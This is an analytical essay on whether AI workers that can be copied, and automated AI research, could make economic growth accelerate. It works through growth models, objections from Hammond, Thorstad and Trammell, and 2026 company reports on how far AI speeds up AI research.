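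The best evidence for it is how little the growth rate has changed. American growth returned to about 2% after the Depression and two world wars, and it stayed there while population growth slowed and research expanded enormously. In Jones's account, this steadiness is something of a coincidence, because several temporary boosts with different causes happened to add up to about the same total in each generation.

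But Solow's model assumes a steady rate without explaining it. Bloom's results are also hard to reconcile with the view that 2% is simply the natural pace of technology, because that view does not readily explain why the same pace now takes twenty times as much research as before.

The timing is also a problem for the interrupted loop explanation. Income growth in the United States levelled off around 1870, about a century before world population growth peaked. American and French families were already getting smaller by then, but ideas cross borders, and the number of people worldwide who could contribute to them was still growing faster and faster. The fall in fertility is therefore a good explanation of why population stopped accelerating after the 1960s, and a partial one for GWP, but it doesn't explain why income per person in the richest countries stopped accelerating much earlier.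 Diminishing returns to research are a more likely cause of that.

If 2% growth is normal, rich countries should keep growing at about that rate after the number of researchers levels off. If Jones is right, growth should drift down towards 0.3% a year, and towards zero once population falls. Growth in the coming decades would test these views only if humans kept doing most of the research.

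## What happens to growth if workers can be built or copied?

An AI worker would be a computer program running on hardware, sometimes with a robot body. Its owner could copy the program in moments and buy more hardware with the revenue from what earlier AI workers produced. If such workers could do everything people do, the supply of labour would no longer depend on how many children people have or how long those children take to grow up.

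### How AI would change the reproduction technology

| | Human worker | AI worker |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more | about ten years of an adult's time, on Jones's figure | hardware, energy and sometimes a robot body |
| Time until it can work | about 20 years | as long as the hardware takes to make |
| Training | each person starts from the beginning | train one, then copy it |
| Who decides how many | parents | investors |
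| Usual effect of higher wages in a rich country | fewer births | more machines worth building |

Hanson's IEEE Spectrum essay *Economics Of The Singularity* considers whole brain emulations, which would be computer models of particular people's brains, detailed enough to behave as those people would. He suggests that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Owners could train a few emulations intensively and copy only the best. Erdil and Besiroglu make the same point about AI in general. If training a system costs $1 billion and a million copies go to work, the training costs $1,000 per copy.

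Better software could also increase the number of workers without new hardware. If a program needs half as much computing as before, the same chips can run twice as many copies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls such improvements "population growth for AI labor".

The biggest change is that higher wages would encourage investors to build more workers, whereas they discourage parents from having children. Suppose raising a child takes ten years of a parent's time. That time is worth $500,000 if the parent earns $50,000 a year, and $1 million if the parent earns $100,000. A machine that costs $500,000 and does one person's job would earn its owner 10% a year at the lower wage and 20% at the higher one, before running costs and wear. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if it is possible to build machines that can do all work, rising wages will eventually make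 them profitable, even if their cost never falls.

In Hanson's model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, investors build no machine workers while one would earn less than an ordinary computer of the same price. Once a machine worker would earn as much, they keep building them until competition equalizes the two returns. Wages then fall along with the price of computers, possibly below what a human needs to live on, although people who own machines could still get richer. This resembles Malthus's account of human population, except that the number of workers can grow as quickly as factories can make them.

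Investors also need a reason to keep reinvesting. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes artificial labour as something that works like labour but people own and accumulate like capital. It treats technological self-replication and financial self-sustenance as separate conditions. Machines could build more machines but earn too little to cover the cost.

### The Duplicator and the broken link

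Davidson argued in 2021 that AI would restore the link between higher output and more minds. He says this link broke in about 1880, when extra output in developed countries began to make people richer instead of more numerous. If AI could do all human work, output could buy more labour again, this time in the form of machines. Extra output could then increase labour, capital and technology, and the increasing returns that come from sharing ideas could speed up growth again.

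Davidson's date for the break is a slight simplification, since world population growth kept rising until the 1960s. He also argues that falling fertility, rather than diminishing returns to research, ended the acceleration. In the models he examines, growth accelerates whenever labour responds to output, even with modern estimates of how much harder ideas are getting to find. Kremer's model is an exception if land's share of production is as high as one third, so Davidson may be right about the cause, but the result is sensitive to land's share.

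In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky makes a similar argument using a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies people. The copies are adults with all the original's skills and memories. In his numerical example, 100 people each produce one unit of goods a year, and every ten units produced are enough to make one copy. The 100 people also have enough ideas to raise productivity by 5%. The table continues the example, with the productivity gain rising in proportion to the number of people.

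| Year | People | Output per person | Total output | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 16% |
| 5 | 151 | 1.25 | 189 | 21% |
| 10 | 302 | 2.01 | 607 | 38% |
| 15 | 1,085 | 5.93 | 6,429 | 146% |

Growth accelerates only when people both copy workers and come up with new ideas. Output would grow by 10% a year forever with copying alone, and by 5% with new ideas alone.

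In Karnofsky's example, making the first copy takes ten years of one person's output, the same as a birth in Jones's simulation, but later copies take fewer years as people become more productive. By year 10, one person can produce enough for a copy in five years, and by year 15 in less than two.

The example assumes that 100 people can always find another 5%, so it leaves out diminishing returns to research. Karnofsky acknowledges this and says progress speeds up only if the population grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. The example also leaves out land, machines and anything else the copies would need for their work.

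### When machines supply the labour

We can include machines with the formula for how fast their number grows:

growth rate of machines = s × Y/K − d

K is the stock of machines, Y is annual output, s is the share of output spent on new machines, and d is the share of machines that wear out each year. The stock grows at a yearly rate of sY/K − d. Suppose each unit of machines initially produces 0.5 units of output a year, half of output goes into new machines, and 10% of machines wear out each year. The stock then initially grows at 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.15, or 15% a year.

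Adding machines can't sustain growth if the number of human workers is fixed. Davidson gives the example of making more and more laptops for the same number of people. The first ones are useful, but eventually nobody is free to use another. If capital's share of production is one third, doubling the machines raises output by only 26%, so output per machine falls.

| Machines, as a multiple of the starting number | Growth of machines with fixed human labour | Growth of machines when they also supply labour |
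|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 5.7% | 15% |
| 3.95 | 0% | 15% |
| 100 | never reached | 15% |

With fixed human labour, the economy stops growing when it has almost four times as many machines and 58% more output. At that point, all investment goes into replacing machines that wear out. Only more workers or better technology can produce further growth.

If machines can do the work as well, nobody has to find a person to operate each new one. Some machines serve as tools and others as workers, and doubling both doubles output. Output is then proportional to capital:

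Y = aK

Here a is output per unit of capital. The growth rate becomes s × a − d, which doesn't depend on how many machines there already are. With a at 0.5, output grows by 15% a year indefinitely. If a doubles to 1, growth rises to 40%.

Growth depends heavily on how much people invest. If they put a quarter of output into machines instead of half, growth falls from 15% to 2.5%, which is slower than the world economy grows today. Half is a lot to invest. Erdil and Besiroglu cite saving rates of 40% in East Asia as a historical precedent, which would give 10% growth. So copying workers could give fast growth, but only if the machines produce enough, last long enough and earn enough to attract the investment.

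In many of Davidson's models, growth can accelerate even if machines are imperfect replacements for people. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour only has to be above 1, which means that some number of machines, perhaps a very large one, could replace any worker. If it is below 1, a fixed number of people limits output however many machines there are, so work that only people can do becomes very important.

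Growth also depends on whether machines can do the work of making more machine labour. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) compares two versions of an economic model. When only people can do certain jobs in the AI industry, growth stops once the rest of the economy has fully adopted AI. Growth continues if AI can take over those jobs too.

### Copying workers and improving them

In the example above, growth of 15% a year would be an enormous but one-time increase in the growth rate. Copying more workers makes the economy larger without making it grow any faster. The growth rate rises again only if each unit of capital produces more.

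If output per unit of capital improves by 2% a year, it doubles every 35 years, so the growth rate of machines rises from 15% to 40% after 35 years and to 90% after 70. This growth is super-exponential, but it doesn't reach infinity at a finite date. That would require technological progress to speed up as the economy grew, which might happen if machines also did the research.

In the 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would greatly raise growth, even if research continued at its present pace. Better technology already makes each worker more productive. In an economy run by machines, it would also make the number of workers grow faster, which it doesn't do today.

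*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a model where firms use data to automate more tasks. Growth stays finite if only data or only capital accumulates, but if both do, output goes to infinity at a finite date because each makes the other more useful.

Land and other natural resources weaken this result. If their share of production is fixed, steady technological progress gives a steady growth rate:

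growth rate of output = growth rate of technology / share of inputs that can't grow

In an economy with a fixed number of human workers, labour and land together receive about two thirds of income. Dividing technology growth of 1% a year by that share gives output growth of 1.5%. If machines supply the labour, the divisor is the share of natural resources alone, which Trammell and Korinek put at less than 5%. The same technological progress would then produce growth of 20% a year if the share were 5%, or 10% a year if it were 10%.

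With this kind of limit, steady technological progress raises growth once, and copying alone eventually stops producing growth, though that could take a very long time. In the earlier example, with resources at 5% of production, the number of machines would increase about 90 million-fold before growth ended. Trammell and Korinek reasonably treat the limit as a technicality when the share is this small. The limit matters more if resources are hard to replace, because their share would then rise as they became scarce.

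Copying workers has a smaller effect in Hanson's growth model, which assumes stronger diminishing returns and computer prices that halve every two years. When machines begin to replace human labour, growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year. But if we put constant computer prices into his formula, growth rises only from 2.9% to 4.3%. Almost all of the jump comes from the falling price of workers, and very little from being able to copy them. Hanson writes in *IEEE Spectrum* that making workers faster than people can raise them could by itself easily "double or quadruple growth rates", which is more than his formula gives at constant computer prices.

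Computer prices have also been falling more slowly than he assumed. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving time of about 2.5 years, which would reduce the 45% to 37%. That is still explosive growth, but it would continue only while computers kept getting cheaper at that rate.

### Three arguments for growth above 30%

Erdil and Besiroglu offer three arguments for explosive growth. One is that machine labour would restore increasing returns. In their model, output is proportional to A × K^β, where A is technology and β measures how much output rises when machines, including machine workers, increase. Growth is hyperbolic if:

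m/b + β > 1

As before, m measures how well research can be done in parallel and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With m/b at 0.32, any β above 0.68 is enough. The model assumes that investment can pay for machine researchers as well as machine workers.

This is the same condition as in Kremer's farming economy, with natural resources in place of land. It was borderline in the farming economy, but it holds easily with natural resources at 5% of production. The loop could therefore be stronger with machines than it ever was with people.

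Their argument from the number of digital workers does not require technological progress. On their assumptions, investors could build AI workers fast enough for the economy to grow by 30% a year if each worker costs at most s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the share of output invested.

| Cost of an AI worker | Share of output that must be invested |
|---|---|
| $15,000 | 20% |
| $50,000 | 46% |
| $115,000 | 83% |
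| $150,000 | 100% |

Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate is $15,000. It assumes that the human brain performs 10^15 operations per second and that software is as efficient as the brain. If the brain instead performs 10^16, which is within the published range, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. The estimate also excludes robot bodies. An industrial robot costs around $100,000, so if every worker needed one, the required investment would be 83% of output.

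If the machines wore out faster, losing 30% of their value each year, the required investment in the first row would double to 40%. Cheaper hardware, or software more efficient than the brain, would reduce the cost. I put much less weight on the 20% figure than on the general lesson that the price of a worker determines whether copying gives growth of 3% or 30%.

Finally, they argue that rapid automation could cause explosive growth for a while, even if it didn't permanently change the growth rate. If AI cheaply automated 90% of tasks and people moved to the rest, output could rise 100-fold under a moderate assumption about how well one task can replace another. That would mean growth of 58% a year if the rise took ten years, but less than 10% a year if it took fifty. This also depends on an almost unlimited supply of machine labour for the automated tasks. If AI only increased the work done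 on each task tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold, which is 26% a year over a decade.

After weighing the arguments and objections, Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can automate nearly all work. They advise against confidence either way, because the forecast applies economic models far outside the conditions they were tested in.

### Does everything depend on one exponent?

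Samuel Hammond thinks these results are built into the models. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), he points out that Y = aK is a special case of Y = aK^α in which α is exactly 1. If α is even slightly below 1, extra machines eventually stop producing growth, and if it is slightly above 1, output goes to infinity. Nobody can measure the exponent accurately enough to know which case applies.

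He is right about the distant future, but a small difference in the exponent takes a long time to matter. The table uses the earlier example, with growth starting at 15% and technology fixed.

| Machines, as a multiple of the starting number | Growth of machines if α = 0.95 | α = 1 | α = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 15% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 3% | 15% | 40% |

Even with α at 0.95, the number of machines is still growing by 8% a year after a thousandfold increase. The exponent determines whether growth eventually speeds up or dies out, but all three values allow a very large expansion first.

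The objection is stronger if the exponent α could be far below 1. At 0.68, the lowest value that Erdil and Besiroglu's condition allows, growth falls to 2% after a tenfold increase in machines and stops before a twentyfold increase, unless better technology makes up the difference. Hammond doubts that it would. He expects the return to research, which is 0.32 in their calculation, to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough. Growth would then stop accelerating. A large one-time step would still be possible if α were close to 1.

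Some models are as delicate as he says. In one version of Hanson's model, technology improves as people gain experience of production. When human labour's share falls from 25% to 24.1%, the economy's doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. At 24%, steady growth is no longer possible and the growth rate rises without limit. A model this sensitive to small changes in labour's share is unsuitable for forecasting a date.

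Davidson replies that steady growth also needs a finely balanced exponent. He cites a proof by the economist Jakub Growiec that a wide class of models gives constant exponential growth only when some parameter takes exactly the right value. A small change makes growth speed up or slow down. The need for an exact value is therefore no reason to prefer a forecast of 2% growth forever, though this doesn't make explosive growth any more likely. Some forces might hold growth steady without such a coincidence. Davidson discusses a model in which new firms keep dividing up research spending, but he doubts that it describes the real economy.

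Hammond also compares AI workers to migrant workers in Qatar, whose pay is low because there are so many of them. The comparison works if only the number of workers rises. In the models above, investors also build factories and tools for the new workers to use, so output can grow as fast as the number of workers even if each worker earns little.

His own forecast is a series of temporary surges as AI spreads through the economy, with faster growth for a while and then a higher steady rate. He finds it hard to imagine sustained growth of 30%. This forecast is much closer to a one-time step than to the status quo, so he disagrees with Davidson more about how much growth would rise than about whether it would.

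### What carries over from history

Trammell and Korinek note that their model of automated production with limited natural resources becomes Kremer's model if we replace machines with a population that grows in proportion to output. So if Kremer was right about the past, the same mechanism could operate again with machines in place of people.

The speed would be different, however. The slope of Kremer's fitted line depends on how inventive people were, how they farmed and how quickly they had children, so we can't use it to predict what a billion AI workers would do.

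Karnofsky goes further than this by saying that a return to the historical pattern "loosely implies" an economy of infinite size sometime in the next century. He takes the timing from Roodman's curve, which describes a world where workers took twenty years to raise. His own example shows why the date doesn't carry over to a world where workers can be copied. With the same loop between ideas, output and people, growth passes 30% a year in year 9 if each copy costs 10 units, but not until year 36 if each costs 100.

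Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles in weeks has the same problem, because we can't use the size of past jumps in growth to estimate how fast a factory can make computers.

The case for a one-time step depends only on machines being able to do nearly all work, including building more machines, at a price that makes them worth buying. It doesn't depend on the historical loop, so someone who agrees with Garfinkel that history contains a single transition could still expect this step. Better evidence that growth accelerated smoothly in the past also wouldn't show that such machines will be cheap enough.

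Machines also differ from people as customers. When population doubled in a Malthusian world, output could double while each person ate the same amount as before. If AI workers double output and the human population stays the same, each person has to consume twice as much, or the extra output has to go into investment. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes explosive growth harder if AI doesn't also speed up research. But they point out that in most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents would increase output by orders of magnitude without any new technology. Hammond replies that even the rich have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they own.

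## Would automated research keep growth rates rising?

Copying workers can raise growth to a higher steady rate, but the rate keeps rising only if technology improves faster and faster. That could happen if AI also did the research, including research on AI itself. Each improvement in AI software would let more AI researchers run on the same chips and look for the next improvement. But the next one may be harder to find, so progress would speed up only if the extra researchers more than made up for the added difficulty.

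### The research equation with AI researchers

In Jones's research equation, technology improves by d × L^m × A^(1−b) a year, where L is the number of researchers. Suppose that AI does all the research on AI software. A is then the efficiency of that software, and C is the available computing power. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives:

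dA/dt = d × C^m × A^(1 + m − b)

Progress accelerates if the exponent on A is above 1. This happens when m is larger than b, meaning that the extra researchers speed up research by more than the extra difficulty slows it down.

If m is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 62% faster. Progress then speeds up if b is 0.5, because each doubling of efficiency makes the next percentage gain only 41% harder to find. It slows down if b is 0.9, because the next gain is 87% harder to find. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year, that computing power stays constant, and that every improvement reaches the AI researchers immediately.

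| | m = 0.7, b = 0.5 | m = 0.7, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent on A | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Time for the second doubling | 0.87 years | 1.15 years |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 0.29 years | 3.5 years |
| Total time for ten doublings | 5.8 years | 20 years |
| Time until infinity | 7.7 years | never |

Even the slower case would be a big change. If b is 0.9 and a fixed number of human researchers take one year to achieve the first doubling, they would need about 590 years in total to achieve ten doublings.

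Computing power would probably grow too. With b at 0.9, software efficiency would eventually grow 3.5 times as fast as computing power, or about 35% a year if computing power grew by 10% a year. If people did the research instead and their number grew by 10% a year, efficiency would grow by only about 8% a year. So automating research could produce a large one-time increase in the growth rate even if m is smaller than b.

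### Estimates for software, chips and factories

We can estimate m/b from historical data by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If the technology has grown faster than the effort, m is larger than b. For the American economy as a whole, Jones's figures give a ratio of only about one third. The estimates for software in Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) are much higher:

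| Technology | m/b |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Problem-solving programs | 3.5 |
| AI software, after adjustments | 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) |

The first four rows measure how much less computing power a program needs to do the same job. Better AI software also lets a system do jobs it couldn't do before, which raises the ratio. A shortage of computing power for experiments lowers it. The estimate in the last row includes both effects, and its range is so wide that Forethought puts the chance that software improvements alone would sustain an acceleration at about 50%.

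AI could also design better chips. Chip technology has recently had a ratio of about 5 when measured against all research inputs, or about 3 if human thinking is 60% of those inputs. Better chips would also let companies train more capable AI, which might double the ratio to 6. Forethought reduces this to about 4 because the easiest improvements are disappearing, then lowers it further because experts think current chip designs are approaching physical limits. It estimates a 65% chance that this loop could sustain an acceleration on its own. A ratio of 4 would normally justify more confidence, so the 65% estimate presumably reflects doubt about whether past progress in chips is a good guide to the future.

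The third loop is chip production, in which robots build the factories that make chips. As with the self-building machines in the last section, any improvement in robot technology is enough to make growth accelerate, unless raw materials become too hard to extract. Forethought gives this loop an 80% chance of sustaining acceleration.

The ratios add up when several loops run together, so the estimated chance rises to 75% for software and chip technology combined, and to 90% for all three. All these percentages leave out regulation and other human causes of delay. The loops could also fail together. For example, all of them would weaken if extra intelligence turned out to be of little help in research.

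### When fields of research help each other

Davidson and colleagues model research as a network in which progress and automation in one field make research in other fields more productive. Fields that would each slow down on their own can then accelerate together.

Suppose there are two fields, software and chips. In each, a 1% advance in the technology increases the yearly improvement by only 0.8%. The yearly improvement grows more slowly than the technology itself, so the percentage growth rate falls. Now suppose that a 1% advance in either field also increases the yearly improvement in the other by 0.3%. If both fields advance by 1%, the yearly improvement in each rises by 1.1%, which is faster than the technology itself, so the percentage growth rate rises.

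The spillovers don't have to be equal. The strength of the loop depends on the two multiplied together, so an effect of 0.9% from software to chips and 0.1% from chips to software would give the same result. If either is zero, there is no loop, so a small amount of automation outside software could make a large difference.

Economic output can reinforce the loop as well, because a richer economy can pay for more research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply this model to AI. They find that progress accelerates if the strengths of three effects add up to more than 1:

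- Better AI finds better algorithms, which make AI better still.
- Better AI raises output, which pays for more data and more computing power to train AI.
- Better AI raises output, which pays for more computing power to do research.

If the strengths are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates, although none of the effects would be enough on its own. The calculation assumes that new investment in data and computing power rises in proportion to output.

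Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. They assume that AI does all software research and that 5% of the work in other sectors is automated. The model reaches a singularity, meaning infinite growth at a finite date, within six years.

The six years begin only once AI does all software research, so the simulation doesn't predict a calendar date. It also projects trends from a period when people did most of the research and spending on it grew very quickly. Davidson and colleagues say the result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. That condition is demanding, because the remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate.

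### Has AI progress become self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues ask how close AI companies are to this kind of acceleration. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power. To keep the calculation simple, they leave out the economic effects, which they expect to be slower.

They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Their calculation has three steps:

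1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort eventually makes software about 1% more efficient.
2. Software that is 1% more efficient gains about 0.065 points on the index.
3. To keep the loop going, those 0.065 points must increase research effort by at least 1%, so a full point must increase it by about 15%.

For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. If switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research 15% more productive, the company would meet the condition.

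Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would take about a ninefold gain over the same 16 points. The staff's figure is also very likely too high, and a twofold gain would be only 4.4% a point.

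The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published figures for that vary widely. The table shows the threshold at different growth rates of algorithmic efficiency, assuming research effort still triples each year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 42% |
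| 2.5 times (the largest models) | 18% |
| 3 times (the main calculation) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

The last row uses a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI. If Ho is right, the 9% estimate is already above the threshold. But research effort may now be more than tripling each year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. So it would be unwise to conclude much from 9% being less than 15%.

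The gain per point also seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their model can be used to estimate how much further the gain might rise. Older studies imply that one extra index point is worth as much as running 15–30% more copies of an AI. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers gives the effect on total research effort. If all the spending went to running them, one extra point would add 15–30%, enough to reach the threshold. If half did, and the rest went to experiments and people, it would add 8–15%.

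Progress could therefore fall short of the threshold now and pass it once AI does all the research, the case Davidson and colleagues simulate. Whether it does depends heavily on how much of the budget must still go to experiments.

### Can a million researchers work at once?

The research equation allows for some duplicated effort, since m can be below 1. But it assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. With m at 0.7, a million times as many researchers would make a year's progress in about 33 minutes.

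Philip Trammell, who co-wrote the survey of growth models, finds this implausible. His 2026 paper, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times.

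A second identical research team may not double research output the way a second identical factory doubles robot output, because both teams may write the same paper. More researchers are useful only if they can divide up the work, do different parts at the same time and combine the results. Trammell calls the tools for doing this "parallelization technology". For example, an accurate simulator would let engineers test many factory designs at once, and software that coordinates AI agents lets one project use more of them. In his model, the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for using them in parallel.

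| How fast parallelization technology improves | Effect of automating research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | Growth explodes, as in the standard model |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than technology in general | Growth explodes later |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | The growth rate rises but doesn't keep accelerating |

We can't tell from the historical estimates of m/b which row applies, because a shortage of researchers has probably limited progress more than the difficulty of coordinating them has. If m is smaller than b, software improvements on fixed computing power won't cause an explosion in this model either. If m is larger, an explosion is possible but no longer certain.

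AI research has two obvious limits of this kind. Some calculations in every experiment must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods make each experiment finish sooner. Coordination is also difficult, since a million AI researchers would need to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating work.

New copies of an AI model start out trained and can easily share code and results, which gives them some advantages over human researchers. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. However, copies of the same model tend to have the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did together. Companies might eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because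 they can retrain AI systems in ways that aren't possible with people.

None of this limits how much each researcher can improve. If AI researchers get better at choosing what to work on, progress can speed up without any more of them. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably cause a technological explosion, but he argues that forecasts of its timing are missing an important number, the point at which adding researchers stops helping. Experimenters could estimate it by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period.

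### Experiments and computing power

AI companies already use most of their research computing power for experiments. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power went to experiments in 2024, and 10% to the final training of models it released. Automated researchers would have many more ideas to test, but not necessarily more chips to test them on.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, half of the effect of extra research effort comes from researchers and half from computing power for experiments. Better software increases only the researchers' half, so their exponent falls from 0.7 to 0.35. With b at 0.5, progress now slows down instead of accelerating.

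More efficient software would also reduce the computing power that some experiments need, which would offset part of this loss. Better researchers might learn more from each experiment by choosing experiments more carefully. But nobody knows how far good judgement can replace computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this from changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing power, but their results were inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

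Some discoveries may also be useful only in very large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms have improved much faster for the largest models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping as soon as they outrun the computing power available for training. AI researchers could then suddenly make algorithms much better, but companies would have to wait for more chips before benefiting.

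A more optimistic explanation is that researchers looked for methods that work best in large models because companies were building larger models every year. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for and find different methods. The historical data can't show whether researchers depended on growing computing power or simply took advantage of it.

Data could be another bottleneck. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress has really come from better data. Filtering out low-quality text probably gives only a one-time gain, but AI could help create new training tasks, so this bottleneck may be easier to remove than a shortage of chips.

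### Do diminishing returns rule out an explosion?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the growth assumptions behind these arguments are far too ambitious. His paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) criticises the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model he discusses, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, not just a demonstration that it is possible.

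He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish go first, and each catch takes longer than the last. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't help, because the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the people working on them.

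Thorstad is right that AI can't abolish diminishing returns, but the research equation already includes them. The outcome depends on whether difficulty rises faster than research effort. With m at 0.7 and b at 0.5, a thousandfold improvement in software makes the next gain 32 times as hard, but the larger AI workforce does 126 times as much research. Thorstad warns that even weak diminishing returns become very large over many cycles of self-improvement, but in this example research effort also compounds, and it does so faster.

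One of his main examples, the 18-fold rise from 1971 to 2014 in the effort needed to keep improving computer chips, supports his case less than it seems to. Chip density rose about three-million-fold over the same period. If no effort was duplicated, b was only about 0.2 and m/b was about 5, which means diminishing returns were very weak. An AI workforce that grew in proportion to chip density would have grown far faster than the difficulty of improving chips.

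The objection is much stronger if b rises as a field gets closer to its limits. An estimate of b from a tenfold improvement may not hold for a millionfold one. The drug figures suggest that some fields have much stronger diminishing returns than chips do, and improving chips faster wouldn't by itself produce more drugs.

Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of an algorithm without limit but can't improve the rest, the algorithm can never run more than ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues agree that this could happen in AI research. For example, if code already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. They expect such bottlenecks to cause temporary growth spurts, since progress may accelerate while AI works on the parts it is good at, then slow until it can improve the others.

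His demand for strong evidence seems reasonable for the claim that intelligence will increase by many orders of magnitude. It is less of a problem for the claim that growth might rise from 3% to 30% before it meets a limit, since that would take a much shorter period of acceleration.

### What the AI companies have measured

AI agents already do a lot of research work at the companies that build them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. The agents used by some top researchers cost up to $23,000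 a day.

Even if agents could instantly do 46% of all research work, research would be only 1.85 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 54%. For research to be ten times as fast, agents would have to do 90% of the work instantly.

Many of the published figures measure activity, which can grow much faster than progress. OpenAI said in September that its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures how long the agents ran, not how much they discovered. An agent that spent all night on a failed experiment would raise the figure.

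In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so outsiders can't easily check it.

An earlier Anthropic experiment tested research judgement by comparing Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice was at least as good 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is useful evidence because poor judgement is one of the main reasons to think AI will keep needing people to direct it. But the experiment tested single decisions, and a research project needs many good decisions in a row.

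Anthropic's estimate of its overall speedup is much more modest. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Claude was already writing a large majority of the company's code. The Decoder reports that one reason for the gap is that people have to review the code, and this review has become the bottleneck.

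Google's statements about whether its AI research is accelerating seem to conflict. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research and development, although AI had begun to automate some parts of it. That same week, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in a round-table discussion that the company's AI development was speeding up and that its models had begun to help build their successors. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported both statements in *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026).

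In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that AI systems helping to improve themselves had been a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and in how quickly Google released them (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four versions between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process could run without people.

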